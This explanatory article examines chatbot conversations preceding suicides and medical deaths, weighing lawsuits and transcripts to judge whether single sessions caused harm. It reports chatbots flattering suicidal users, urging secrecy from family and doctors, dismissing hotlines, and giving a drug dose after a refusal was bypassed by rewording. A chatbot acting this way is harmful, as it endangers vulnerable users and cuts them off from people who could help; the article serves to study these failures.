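# Chatbot harms that are complete before anyone can correct them: single conversations with vulnerable users

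## What counts as a harm completed within one conversation?

A chatbot is a program that answers a person's messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to continue the text they receive in a fitting way. People use chatbots for homework, recipes and computer code, and also ask them about illness, money, love and whether to go on living. Some people have hurt themselves, made dangerous medical decisions or lost their savings after these conversations, and in some of those cases nobody else knew what the chatbot had written until it was too late to help.

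Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from lawsuits and press reports based on them, so it matters what kind of evidence supports a claim. A transcript shows what each side wrote and, usually, when. A complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit) contains what the plaintiff hopes to prove, and the plaintiff's lawyers choose which lines of the transcript to include. Court findings and controlled studies are stronger evidence than either, but they exist for few of these cases.

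Anyone in crisis can call or text 988 in the United States, or contact Samaritans in the United Kingdom.

### Messages, sessions and conversations

A conversation is a single thread of messages between a user and a chatbot. The user can leave and resume it later, so it may last four minutes or several weeks. A session is one unbroken sitting, and one conversation can include many sessions. Much of the confusion about these cases comes from treating the two as the same.

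Within a conversation, each of the model's replies depends on what both sides have already written. Less carries over from one conversation to the next, though often more than users expect. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot can draw on past chats, saved details about the user, standing instructions, and files or connected apps such as email, but it does not keep everything. A user can switch memory off, or open a temporary chat, which adds nothing to memory but may still use what is already there. A new conversation may therefore begin with the user's nickname, diagnosis and recent break-up already available to the chatbot.

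For a long time, warning signs carried over from one chat to the next less well than nicknames did. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond properly when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. The following May, it addressed this with safety summaries, described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) as short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A specially trained model writes them, OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only where there is a serious safety concern.

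Normally no human reads these conversations as they happen. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that scan users' messages and trained staff who review what those systems flag. Anthropic tells users that by default its employees cannot open their conversations, except when users agree to share them or to enforce its usage policy. Even flagged messages may wait for review. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to read.

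### Who is a vulnerable user?

A vulnerable user is someone whose state or situation makes them more likely to follow bad advice, or makes the advice more damaging if they do. Crisis, illness, youth, delusion, addiction and debt can all have this effect, and most of them come and go. OpenAI gives the example of someone who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they have realised they are invincible and can drive around the clock. The chatbot might treat this as play and ask curious questions, which could subtly reinforce the belief. The same questions would pose no particular danger to that person after a week of proper sleep.

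People can become vulnerable after they sign up, so a company cannot identify all vulnerable users at that point and steer them towards a gentler product. A manic episode or a gambling loss will show up, if at all, in what the person types that night. Age is a partial exception because it is a stable fact about the account holder, and OpenAI has added protections for users it knows to be under 18.

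People can also be vulnerable without any mental disturbance. Someone whose life depends on a daily medicine can be calm, clever and well informed, and one wrong answer about that medicine could still kill them.

### How long the harm takes

Cases that look alike in a headline can differ enormously in how long they took.

In the fastest cases, known here as the same-session pattern, the user acts on the chatbot's advice before the conversation ends. For example, someone asks late at night whether something is safe, is told yes, and does it with the chat still open. Another user, who is in debt and urged on by the replies, sends away the last of their savings before closing the window.

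In other cases, one conversation starts a course of action that continues for days or weeks. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports on a suit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive. A chatbot can produce a plan like that in one conversation, but the harm requires the person to keep following it, and a doctor, a pharmacist or a relative might notice on any of those days.

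In the slowest cases, the harm builds up over months and many conversations, the last of them just before the act. Newspapers understandably print that last conversation, but it may not be the one that contributed most to the harm.

Only the same-session pattern is a single-conversation harm in the strict sense. In this pattern, the decisive advice or encouragement and the serious harm that results both occur within one session or its immediate aftermath, before anyone else reviews the exchange. The name is a little loose because the unit that counts is the session, and OpenAI uses "single-conversation" more broadly for tests on one long thread. No exact number of hours would be defensible for "immediate aftermath", which means that the person goes from the chat to the act without returning to the rest of their life in between.

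The slower patterns can end just as badly, but they leave more chances to step in. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name someone for OpenAI to alert if the user appears to be in serious danger of self-harm. Staff review each case before any alert goes out, and they aim to do so in under an hour. An hour is fast in a three-week decline but too slow for a person who acts ten minutes after reading a reply, even if everything works as designed. The user must also have set the feature up beforehand, which may be a lot to ask of someone already in crisis, as NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) points out.

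OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. ChatGPT may point to a hotline at the first mention of suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. A chatbot is therefore most likely to respond safely in a brief session, but if it doesn't, nobody else has time to help. Some sessions last for hours, which is long enough for the safeguards to weaken but still too short for anyone else to step in.

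The timing matters because a later correction cannot help someone who has already acted on a chatbot's reply, yet confidence in released AI often rests on the developer's ability to correct it later. OpenAI, for example, promises to "learn, improve and course-correct".

### Four tests for placing a case

Since real cases rarely come labelled, it helps to put the same questions to each of them:

1. Did the decisive reply come in one session?
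2. Did the act follow before anyone outside the exchange had reviewed it?
3. Can anyone undo the result?
4. Would the person probably have acted anyway?

The clearest and worst single-conversation harm gets the answers yes, yes, no and probably not.

The first test requires a judgement about what counts as "decisive". This is fairly easy with factual advice, where the person asked whether something was safe, the chatbot answered, and the person did it. It is harder with encouragement, which can be spread over many replies. If two hundred replies over a month all encourage the same thing, picking one as the cause is arbitrary, so the answer to the first test is no.

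For the second test, a reviewer is a person who could act on what they read, such as a relative, a clinician or a member of the company's staff. An automatic crisis message does not count, because it comes from inside the exchange. Whether anyone could have looked in time is also relevant, and is a separate question from whether anyone did.

Death and lasting injury immediately meet the third test. Whether a financial loss meets it depends on whether the money can be recovered. If a bank recalls a transfer the next morning, the customer has suffered only a night of distress, but a loss that nobody can recover is as irreversible as many injuries.

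The fourth test is what lawyers call but-for causation, or whether the harm would have happened without the chatbot's replies. It matters most to any claim about cause, but the evidence for it is usually the weakest. A transcript shows the order of events but omits everything the person did not type, including what they said to friends or had already decided. The test can also compare what happened with either of two alternatives, one with no chatbot and one in which the same chatbot replied well. A person who was in danger long before they opened the app might have come to harm with no chatbot but lived if the chatbot had replied well. Plaintiffs and companies can argue at length without noticing that they have different comparisons in mind.

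### Austin Gordon's thread

Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in the autumn of 2025. His mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in January 2026. The case is useful for trying out the tests because it looks at first like a clear example of a single-conversation harm. There is one thread, with a title, and Gordon left notes asking the people close to him to read it.

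404 Media's *Tell Everyone* (2026), which draws on the memories of Gordon's former partner, Megan Jones, reports that he began using ChatGPT in early 2023, long before the thread started. At first he asked it for silly stories and in-jokes, and how much an average rhinoceros weighs. On Valentine's Day 2024 he told the chatbot he loved it, just to see how it would respond, and it replied, "I appreciate you too." By 2025 it was answering the same remark with "I love you too." In between, OpenAI had released GPT-4o, which the company itself later found too sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users and flatter them. After Gordon broke up with Jones for the last time, ChatGPT promised that he could keep talking to it whatever he did.

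Futurism's *ChatGPT Killed a Man After OpenAI Brought Back “Inherently Dangerous” GPT-4o* (2026) describes the following months, based on the court filing. In April 2025 the chatbot agreed with Gordon that it knew him better than anyone else on the planet. In late August he brought up the death of Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents are also suing OpenAI, and told ChatGPT that Raine's chats resembled the way it talked to him. It replied that its relationship with Gordon was different and that it was aware of the danger.

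Gordon opened the thread on 8 October. Futurism's reporters read all 289 pages of it, so this part does not rely on excerpts chosen by the lawyers. By Gordon's own account, the exchange started as a joke about the state of the world. ChatGPT then described death in consoling terms, and the next day it helped him rework a favourite childhood book into a farewell. He kept returning to the thread over the next few weeks, and in that time the chatbot referred him to a suicide hotline once.

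Gray's allegations go further. Her complaint accuses ChatGPT of convincing her son that choosing to live was the wrong choice, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*. She also alleges that he had told it he did not want to die, according to Courthouse News' *Mother says ChatGPT used son’s favorite book to encourage his suicide*. OpenAI called the death "a very tragic situation" and told CBS News that it was reviewing the filings. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy signed the Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, which lists Gray's suit among the ChatGPT cases in California. The order is a step in organising the litigation and does not determine why Gordon died.

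The case fails the first test because no single sitting stands out as decisive. The farewell text is the most striking thing in the thread, but ChatGPT helped write it on 9 October, and Gordon was still exchanging messages with the chatbot almost three weeks later. If the complaint is right about the earlier attachment, the influence goes back to 2024.

Even the link between the last session and the act is uncertain. Futurism dates his final message to 28 October, and police found his body on 2 November. CBS News reports that the exchange ended three days before they found him, which would be about 30 October, and that he died in November. On those dates, at least a day passed between the conversation and the act.

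The second test gives an odder result, because the act came before any outside review even though there was time for one. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone else read the thread while Gordon was alive. Yet Gordon was seeing a therapist and a psychiatrist throughout, according to the lawsuit, and OpenAI's systems had about three weeks in which to flag the thread. A flag might have had little effect, since the company had written that August that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, and Trusted Contact did not yet exist. This was a failure to check the thread, or to have anyone to alert, so it would be wrong to count it as a harm that happened too quickly for anyone to notice.

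The result is irreversible. No one can say on the present evidence whether Gordon would have acted without the chatbot. He was grieving a relationship and had struggled with his mental health, which suggests he might have. But the complaint claims he told the chatbot he did not want to die, and the preparations the lawsuit describes came at the very end of the thread, which suggests he might not have. It is easier to compare this chatbot with one that replied well than with no chatbot, because it gave only one hotline referral in 289 pages and its replies could have been much better, though whether better replies would have saved him is still a guess.

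Gordon's death therefore belongs with the harms that build up over months, even though the central thread was technically one conversation. The difference affects what could have helped. According to Courthouse News, Gray is asking the court to make OpenAI end conversations automatically when suicide comes up and report suicidal users to their emergency contacts. A report to a relative would have had days or weeks to work during this thread, but might have only minutes when the harm happens within a single session.

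## What happened in the last conversations before suicides?

Austin Gordon apparently stopped writing to ChatGPT at least a day before he died. Others died within hours or minutes of their last message, and their cases come closest to the popular idea of a chatbot talking someone into suicide in one night. The best known are Zane Shamblin, Adam Raine and Alice Carrier, who used ChatGPT, and Sewell Setzer, who used the role-playing service Character.AI. All four had grown attached to a chatbot well before their last session, so the claim that one conversation did the harm depends on how much that session added. No court has decided this in any of the four cases. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (December 2026) describes families who still don't know whether the law can hold the company responsible.

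### Zane Shamblin's last four and a half hours

Shamblin died in the early hours of 25 July 2025, aged 23, two months after finishing a master's degree at Texas A&M University. For their CNN report *You're not rushing. You're just ready*, Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera reviewed nearly 70 pages of his chats from that night and excerpts from thousands of earlier pages. His last session is therefore unusually well documented, and most of what follows comes from the transcript.

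He began the conversation just before midnight by asking ChatGPT whether it remembered an earlier talk of theirs about looking into the abyss, and it said it did. He was alone and drinking, and he told it that he would kill himself later that night, at a point he had set in advance. From then on he reported how close he was to that point, and ChatGPT sometimes asked.

For most of the night, ChatGPT talked with him and agreed with him. It asked about his last unfulfilled dream and what he wanted his final sentence to be. About two hours before he died, it told him he was ready, and at another point it said it was not there to stop him. Twice he mentioned a reason to live. When he said that his cat had once kept him from suicide as a teenager, ChatGPT answered that he would see her again after death. When he regretted that he would miss his brother's graduation, it told him this was not a failure.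 A friend on the phone would have used either remark to try to dissuade him. ChatGPT did occasionally suggest that he could change his mind, and it told him that staying alive would not make him weak.

Shortly before 4 a.m. he wrote what looked like a goodbye, and ChatGPT replied with a long, loving one. Nearly ten minutes later he wrote again, making it clear that he was about to kill himself. ChatGPT only then displayed a safety message, which said that a human would take over. He repeated his goodbye, and ChatGPT gave him a crisis hotline number for the first time that night, about four and a half hours into the conversation. At 4:11 he sent the goodbye once more. ChatGPT praised him and said goodbye, and he did not reply.

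Shamblin probably did not believe the promise of a human by then. According to his parents' lawsuit, ChatGPT has no feature for bringing one in. He had received the same kind of message early that month and asked whether it was true. ChatGPT told him that it could not do that itself and that the message popped up automatically.

His parents' lawyers make stronger claims about the night than CNN's reporters do. Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* alleges that the chatbot pushed him to end his life and gave him detailed instructions. CNN's account describes plenty of encouragement but mentions no instructions. The encouragement is bad enough on its own, and it is the part that journalists have checked against the transcript.

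Shamblin's conversations in the months before look different. He first used ChatGPT in October 2023, for homework. When he mentioned in January 2024 that he had talked to his father about finding a therapist, it urged him to follow through. His family date the change to late 2024, some months after OpenAI released a model that could draw on earlier conversations. By the summer of 2025 he was telling the chatbot that he used AI apps from eleven in the morning until three at night. He first hinted at suicide on 2 June, and ChatGPT recommended a crisis line, but deep inside a long message of praise. On 17 June the police checked on him at his parents' request. The next day ChatGPT told him that he did not owe his parents a quick reply. In early July it offered to help him write them a short message and said this might mean something to them.

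OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and told CNN that it was reviewing the filings. It also pointed to an update meant to help ChatGPT recognise distress, which it made in early October, more than two months after Shamblin's death.

Taken alone, the last night fits the same-session pattern, and it is the strongest evidence in any of these cases that one conversation did harm. He offered reasons to live, and the chatbot's replies played them down. But even his parents allege, in a complaint summarised by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), that months of encouragement to withdraw from other people had made him dependent on the chatbot and severely depressed before the final session began. He also came to that session with a plan, and he had been close to suicide years before he had a chatbot. His case belongs with the harms that build up over months, though it is still quite possible that the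 last session decided whether he survived that night.

### Adam Raine had named a date in August

Raine was a 16-year-old in California who began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, including for homework. He died on 11 April 2025. The fullest public account of his chats is the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, written by his parents' lawyers at Edelson PC, so what follows is allegation. They say he began confiding in the chatbot in late autumn and survived four suicide attempts between 22 March and 4 April.

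They date the final stage from early on 10 April, when Raine wrote that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT replied that he did not owe anyone survival and offered to help him write to them. That night it helped him get alcohol without waking his parents. At 4:33 the next morning he sent a photograph of his preparations with a practical question about them, which ChatGPT answered. Its reply also acknowledged that he was asking about suicide, invited him to talk, and described his wish to die as human and his own. His mother found him a few hours later.

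In that last exchange ChatGPT referred to 1 August as the date he had chosen. A few days earlier Raine had talked of waiting for the first day of school to see whether anything changed. He died almost four months earlier than planned. His attempts in March suggest that he had never reliably been waiting, although the timing alone might suggest that something in the final hours led him to act.

The lawyers also give two dates for the exchange about his parents. Their opening summary puts it five days before his death, and their chronology puts it the day before. The discrepancy matters little to the claim that ChatGPT failed him over several months, but it matters a good deal to any claim about a single night, because only the later date places the exchange in the last stretch of conversation.

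OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI said in court that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT that he had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company also says he got round the chatbot's warnings, looked for information elsewhere, and told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* quotes the broadest part of the defence, which attributes the harm to his "misuse" of the product.

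Much of this is compatible with what the parents allege. Their own lawyers quote him as saying that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, and they concede that ChatGPT often suggested he get help. They also count 1,275 mentions of suicide by the chatbot, so a hundred referrals could easily have appeared among very different replies. They allege that on 27 March ChatGPT told him it was wise for the time being not to open up to his mother. They also allege that when he wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of what he was planning and stop him, it urged him to keep that sign hidden. If those excerpts are fair, a referral on another day does not make up for these replies.

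The misuse argument is about who is responsible, and it doesn't change what the chatbot said. Terms of use that forbid self-harm can do little for a 16-year-old using a chatbot at 4:30 in the morning.

Raine's case developed over months. The most damaging replies in the complaint, which discouraged him from letting his family know, came two weeks before he died. His parents' lawyers also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and that the rate climbed from two or three a week in December to more than twenty a week by April. If so, someone had months to notice. His last exchange looks very bad, but it is weaker evidence for the single-conversation claim than Shamblin's, because Raine had already tried to kill himself four times.

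### Alice Carrier's last two days

Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died on 2 July 2025. She had been diagnosed in high school with borderline personality disorder, which makes strong emotions hard to regulate. Her mother, Kristie Carrier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) contains most of what the public knows about her chats with ChatGPT. Carrier began in November 2023 with technical questions. By March 2024 she was confiding in ChatGPT, and that month she first asked it how to deal with suicidal thoughts. It suggested a helpline, therapy and talking to someone she trusted.

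On 1 July 2025 she told ChatGPT that she was having a breakdown after a quarrel with her partner and had wanted to attempt suicide the day before. It suggested a crisis line, but she answered that they only call the police or hang up. ChatGPT then dropped the suggestion and told her that for people like her, calling one could "feel downright dangerous". When she wrote that there was no other way out, it replied that if anyone told it what she had, it would probably feel the same: "maybe this is just the end". At another point it told her it would not help her die. That evening she again said she wanted to attempt suicide. It gave her the crisis number and advised her to reach out to someone, but also invited her to stay and keep talking.

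Carrier's last exchange began at 3:58 the following afternoon. She feared that her partner would resent her for being depressed and leave. ChatGPT took her side, criticised the partner and hinted that the partner might be seeing someone else. According to the complaint, the partner was with family at her father's house. The lawyers allege that Carrier also sought validation for ending her life, and that ChatGPT did not steer her towards other people as it had before. Hours later the partner asked the police to check on her, and they found her dead.

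Most reports quote the reply about "the end". Carrier's lawyers write on their opening pages that she died within hours of it. However, their own chronology appears to place the reply on 1 July, and Narcity's *New Brunswick woman sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT led to daughter's death* puts her death by the next day, so the reply probably did not come from the last session. From that session, the lawyers mostly single out one-sided talk about a relationship, of a kind many people have heard from a loyal friend. It may still have been dangerous, because Carrier had told ChatGPT the previous day how close she was to suicide and that quarrels with her partner brought it on.

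According to the complaint, a friend was on the way to see Carrier that day and discovered that a bus pass had expired. The friend offered to take a taxi instead, but Carrier did not want to be a nuisance and told the friend not to come. Nothing in the complaint suggests that ChatGPT advised her to do that.

OpenAI has not publicly answered these allegations one by one. A spokesperson called the situation heartbreaking and said the version of ChatGPT Carrier used is no longer available, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). The article also reports the claim that Carrier mentioned suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times and that OpenAI's systems never flagged a conversation for human review.

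Her case also developed slowly, ending in an acute crisis of about three days. The evidence that a single session caused the harm is weaker than in Shamblin's case, because the replies that most plainly endorsed her despair came the day before. That left enough time for a relative or crisis worker to reach her, if anyone had known.

### Sewell Setzer and a fictional character

Character.AI lets people talk with chatbots that play celebrities or invented characters. Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024. According to a lawsuit his mother, Megan Garcia, later filed, he had become intensely attached to a chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen, from *Game of Thrones*, and had withdrawn from the people around him. Garcia alleges that in his final conversations he expressed suicidal thoughts and the character asked him to come home to it as soon as possible. He seems to have died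 almost immediately afterward.

The request to come home doesn't mention death, and it would be an ordinary line in a love story. It could become an invitation to die only for someone who believed that dying was the way to reach the character. A language model can produce a line like that simply by continuing the romance in the conversation so far. That doesn't excuse the message, since the suicidal thoughts were allegedly part of the same conversations, but its force came from a fiction that the user and the chatbot had been building for a long time.

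Although the ending looks as quick as any, the harm in Setzer's case built up slowly, so the case lends little support to the claim that a single conversation can do such harm. The same last messages would probably have meant nothing to someone using the chatbot for the first time.

Kuznia and colleagues report Character.AI's best-known defence, that the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech in the United States, protects what its chatbots produce. A court could accept or reject that argument without anyone establishing how the messages affected him. The company has since added protections for children and teenagers.

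### Encouraging someone and failing to act

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in early February 2025. For months she had confided in ChatGPT, which played a therapist named Harry, and her family found the log only after her death. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) draws on the nearly 1,800-page log. Her parents have not sued anyone, and her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, gave NPR the whole exchange, so this account does not depend on excerpts chosen by a lawyer.

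She had told ChatGPT that she was suicidal, but her human therapist did not know, and neither her parents nor her best friend knew how bad things were. ChatGPT urged her to seek help and recommended the 988 line, but it could not alert anyone. Nobody knows whether she contacted the line. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a connection to a human trained to assess suicide risk. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT can now recognise warning signs that emerge over time and that it encourages people to contact a professional or someone they trust.

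The two comparisons in the but-for test help separate encouraging a suicide from failing to prevent one. If the person would have been safer that night with no chatbot at all, the chatbot did harm, as Shamblin's family believe it did in his last session. If the person would have been in the same danger without it, but a better system would have brought help, the chatbot failed to act. In their own suit against OpenAI, Joshua Enneking's family make a similar complaint about a missing alert.

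The two faults also need different fixes. A company can deal with encouragement by changing what the model writes, but to deal with a failure to act, it needs a way to bring in a human being and rules for when to do so. Even if a chatbot had answered Rottenberg perfectly, the people who loved her would still not have known she was in danger if its response had stayed in the chat window.

Real conversations often contain both faults. Shamblin's chatbot praised his decision and gave him a hotline number far too late. Carrier's chatbot referred her to a crisis line, but when she objected, it agreed that such lines were dangerous. The alleged advice to Raine to hide a warning sign from his family is perhaps the worst of these, because it would have blocked a rescue he was hoping for.

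Reiley's view of her daughter's case complicates the distinction. She believes that talking to the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. If she is right, a chatbot whose replies are mostly kind and sensible can still leave someone worse off than no chatbot would, by taking the place of a person who could have acted. Her belief is hard to test, because without Harry, Rottenberg might have told someone else or nobody.

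Her death fits the slow pattern and doesn't really support the claim that a single conversation does the harm. It does show that a chatbot can fail seriously even when the log contains no obvious encouragement.

### Why transcripts alone cannot settle the cause

The public has seen only parts of most of these records. In a statement on the Raine case, OpenAI complained that the original lawsuit used selective portions of Raine's chats, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. The Decoder reports that the family and their lawyer, Jay Edelson, dispute the company's version. Outsiders cannot check which side chose its excerpts more fairly. Even CNN's reporters saw far more of Shamblin's last night than of the preceding months, which makes it easy to give that night too much weight.

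Publishing every page would show how often ChatGPT referred Raine to help, what it wrote immediately afterwards, and whether the lawyers had left out replies that would change how readers understand the conversations. It would not show how the replies affected him. Raine could have read a hotline number without taking it in, or a cruel sentence could have stayed with him for days. It also would not cover what happened offline, such as the visit that Carrier's friend never made.

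The direction of cause is also unclear. A person who is getting worse will probably spend more time with a chatbot and write darker things to it, but the chatbot may also be making the person worse. Either process would produce the rise in flagged messages that Raine's lawyers describe, and each can worsen the other. Shamblin's sixteen-hour days with AI apps could have been a cause of his isolation, a symptom of it, or both.

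Evidence of earlier danger is also less decisive than it seems. OpenAI can point out that Raine was suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, which makes it more likely that he would have been in danger anyway. But his parents allege that he relied on information from ChatGPT in at least the first of his four attempts in the spring. If that is true, OpenAI cannot treat all four as proof of how he would have fared without ChatGPT.

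The biggest gap in this evidence is that it has no comparison group. These conversations became public because the people in them died. Presumably, other users received similar replies on equally bad nights and survived, perhaps because a friend came over, and others survived because a chatbot answered them well. Their families have no reason to search their laptops, and lawyers have no reason to file their chats in court. A researcher would need those conversations too, with some record of how each person was doing beforehand, to estimate how much a chatbot's reply changes the risk of suicide.

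## When has medical or drug advice from a chatbot led to serious harm?

Medical advice is easier to judge than encouragement because a doctor can read a chatbot's answer and say whether it was wrong, but it is still hard to show that a wrong answer injured anyone. In the three best-known cases, the harm took one night, a few weeks and about three months. Only the one-night case, the overdose of a Californian student named Sam Nelson, comes close to being harm from a single conversation.

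### Sam Nelson's last night

Nelson first asked ChatGPT about drugs in November 2023, when he was 18. He wanted to know how much of a widely sold substance would give him a strong high without an overdose. ChatGPT refused within seconds and told him to talk to a health professional. He replied that he hoped he wouldn't overdose, then closed the tab. SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) draws on his chat logs from the next 18 months, which his mother, Leila Turner-Scott, gave to the paper.

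The refusals became easier to get around. In February 2025 he asked whether he could safely combine a high dose of one drug with another, and ChatGPT told him he could not. He changed "high dose" to "moderate amount", and after a short exchange it gave him specific advice. In another conversation, after he had messaged it for more than nine hours while intoxicated, it praised his plan to take more next time and told him, "You're doing this right."

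Two weeks before Nelson died, a friend used his account to report that he had taken an enormous overdose. ChatGPT correctly replied that this was a life-threatening emergency and that he needed help. But the conversation went on for ten hours, and the answers became more accommodating. When Nelson asked about a worrying symptom and said he didn't want to hear about the dangers, ChatGPT told him it was probably a temporary side effect. Nelson survived that day. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would have refused to answer the question without discussing the dangers.

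On 30 May 2025 Turner-Scott took her 19-year-old son to a clinic because he had told her that month about his drinking and drug use. He had a health screening and left with a number to call for a psychiatric appointment. At 12:21 a.m. the next day he asked ChatGPT whether a sedative would ease the nausea he had from another drug. It warned him that the combination was dangerous and said he should take the sedative only if he had not had alcohol or anything similar. But it then suggested an amount and offered more help if he still felt sick in an hour. His mother found him early that afternoon. The toxicology report listed both drugs and alcohol, which together had probably killed him by stopping his breathing.

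Nelson's parents sued OpenAI on 12 May 2026. According to ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death*, they allege that ChatGPT prescribed the fatal combination without warning him of the risk. The log quoted by SFGATE does contain a warning, but a poor one, because it came with an amount to take, and someone who feels sick at midnight is likely to act on the amount. SFGATE also notes that Nelson did not follow the advice as given, since he had been drinking. Smolin criticizes chatbots for not asking the follow-up questions that safe medical advice depends on. The obvious question here was whether Nelson had drunk anything that night.

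Nelson's case meets the first three tests for a single-conversation harm better than any of the suicides does. The advice about the sedative came in one session, he died within hours, and nobody else saw the exchange in time. The case meets the fourth test less clearly, because he had taken the same two drugs together two weeks earlier and might well have done it again without a chatbot. It is more useful to compare the chatbot with one that replied well, which could have told him not to take the sedative, asked what else he had taken, and urged him to wake his mother, who already knew he was in trouble. He was also trying to stay safe, as Turner-Scott says, so he had some reason to listen.

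The 18 months before that night still matter because ChatGPT's memory of Nelson was full, so his earlier chats were shaping its replies, and it had gotten him used to treating it as a drug adviser. The first refusal suggests that refusing is not enough, since it gave Nelson nothing he could use and he left the conversation still intending to take the drug.

### Bowen Wan's taper

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer at Amazon in Seattle, had severe epilepsy. She averaged more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. New York Times reporters reviewed more than 270,000 messages between her and the chatbot. Their reading of the logs is the best public evidence in the case, and most of the rest comes from her parents' lawsuit,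 filed on 27 October 2026.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died* reports that Wan first discussed changing her medication with ChatGPT in May 2025, because she feared the medication was affecting her work. In November, Amazon told her she would lose her job, and her permission to work in the United States was due to expire in mid-February. In January, she asked ChatGPT how to take less lamotrigine, the epilepsy medicine that was keeping her seizures to a few a month.

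The suit alleges that ChatGPT then planned her withdrawal from the drug. The schedule ran for about 25 days, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026), and the family says that ChatGPT later sped it up. As the dose fell, Wan described confusion, memory gaps and strange episodes. She raised concerns about the process at least 158 times, according to the logs. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but mostly it reassured her. In her last message, on 11 February 2026, the day before she died, she asked about a pain in her head, and ChatGPT reportedly told her that the pain was not dangerous and was part of her recovery.

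The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, the term for when a person with epilepsy dies suddenly and doctors can find no other explanation. Frequent seizures are a known risk factor. A test after her death found far less lamotrigine in her body than the drug needs to work. That fits the family's account but can't prove that the taper killed her, because she was still having seizures on the full dose.

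Wan's case unfolded much more slowly than Nelson's, and a doctor had the best chance of stopping it. The suit alleges that Wan refused a blood test that could have revealed her falling drug level, and that ChatGPT praised her for refusing and advised her to keep the plan from her doctors. According to the Times's reading of the logs, when she said that she distrusted her doctors, the chatbot suggested that their advice came from an aversion to risk. Her father might also have stepped in, since they spoke regularly by phone, but he was in China, and in early February she went silent in the middle of a heated call. Her parents later had to ask acquaintances to check on her.

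If these allegations are accurate, the advice to hide the plan was about as dangerous as the plan, because a slow harm is easier to stop only if other people can see it. ChatGPT was the only adviser Wan told about every symptom.

If the headache was a sign of an emergency, the last reply, the day before she died, was the decisive error, and the case would look more like Nelson's. Nothing public establishes that the headache was such a sign. The weeks of tapering more likely caused her death, which puts it among the harms that one conversation can start but not complete.

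She might have stopped the drug anyway, because she had her own reasons to want a lower dose and had distrusted her doctors for some time. But she raised the same worry 158 times, so she had probably not made up her mind. It is therefore more plausible here than in most of these cases that a firm answer would have changed what she did.

OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking". It said that Wan had used an old version of ChatGPT and that its current models more reliably spot urgent problems. Wan had used GPT-4o, a sycophantic model that OpenAI removed from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after she died. Her parents argue that ChatGPT should not have given medical advice at all.

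### Three months of bromide

The slowest of the three cases was reported by doctors rather than lawyers. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, as listed in Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt, which is sodium chloride, with sodium bromide he bought online. Bromide was once a common sedative, and it builds up in the body.

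Three months later he arrived at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. Bromism was common in the early twentieth century, when it may have accounted for almost one in ten psychiatric admissions, but few doctors see it now. He recovered in hospital.

BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* reports that the doctors could not verify what ChatGPT had told the man. When they asked it a similar question, its answer did include bromide. That answer might suit a chemist looking for a substitute for chloride, for instance in a cleaning product. Without the transcript, nobody can tell whether the man asked a question so general that a true answer led to his poisoning, or whether ChatGPT recommended bromide as food.

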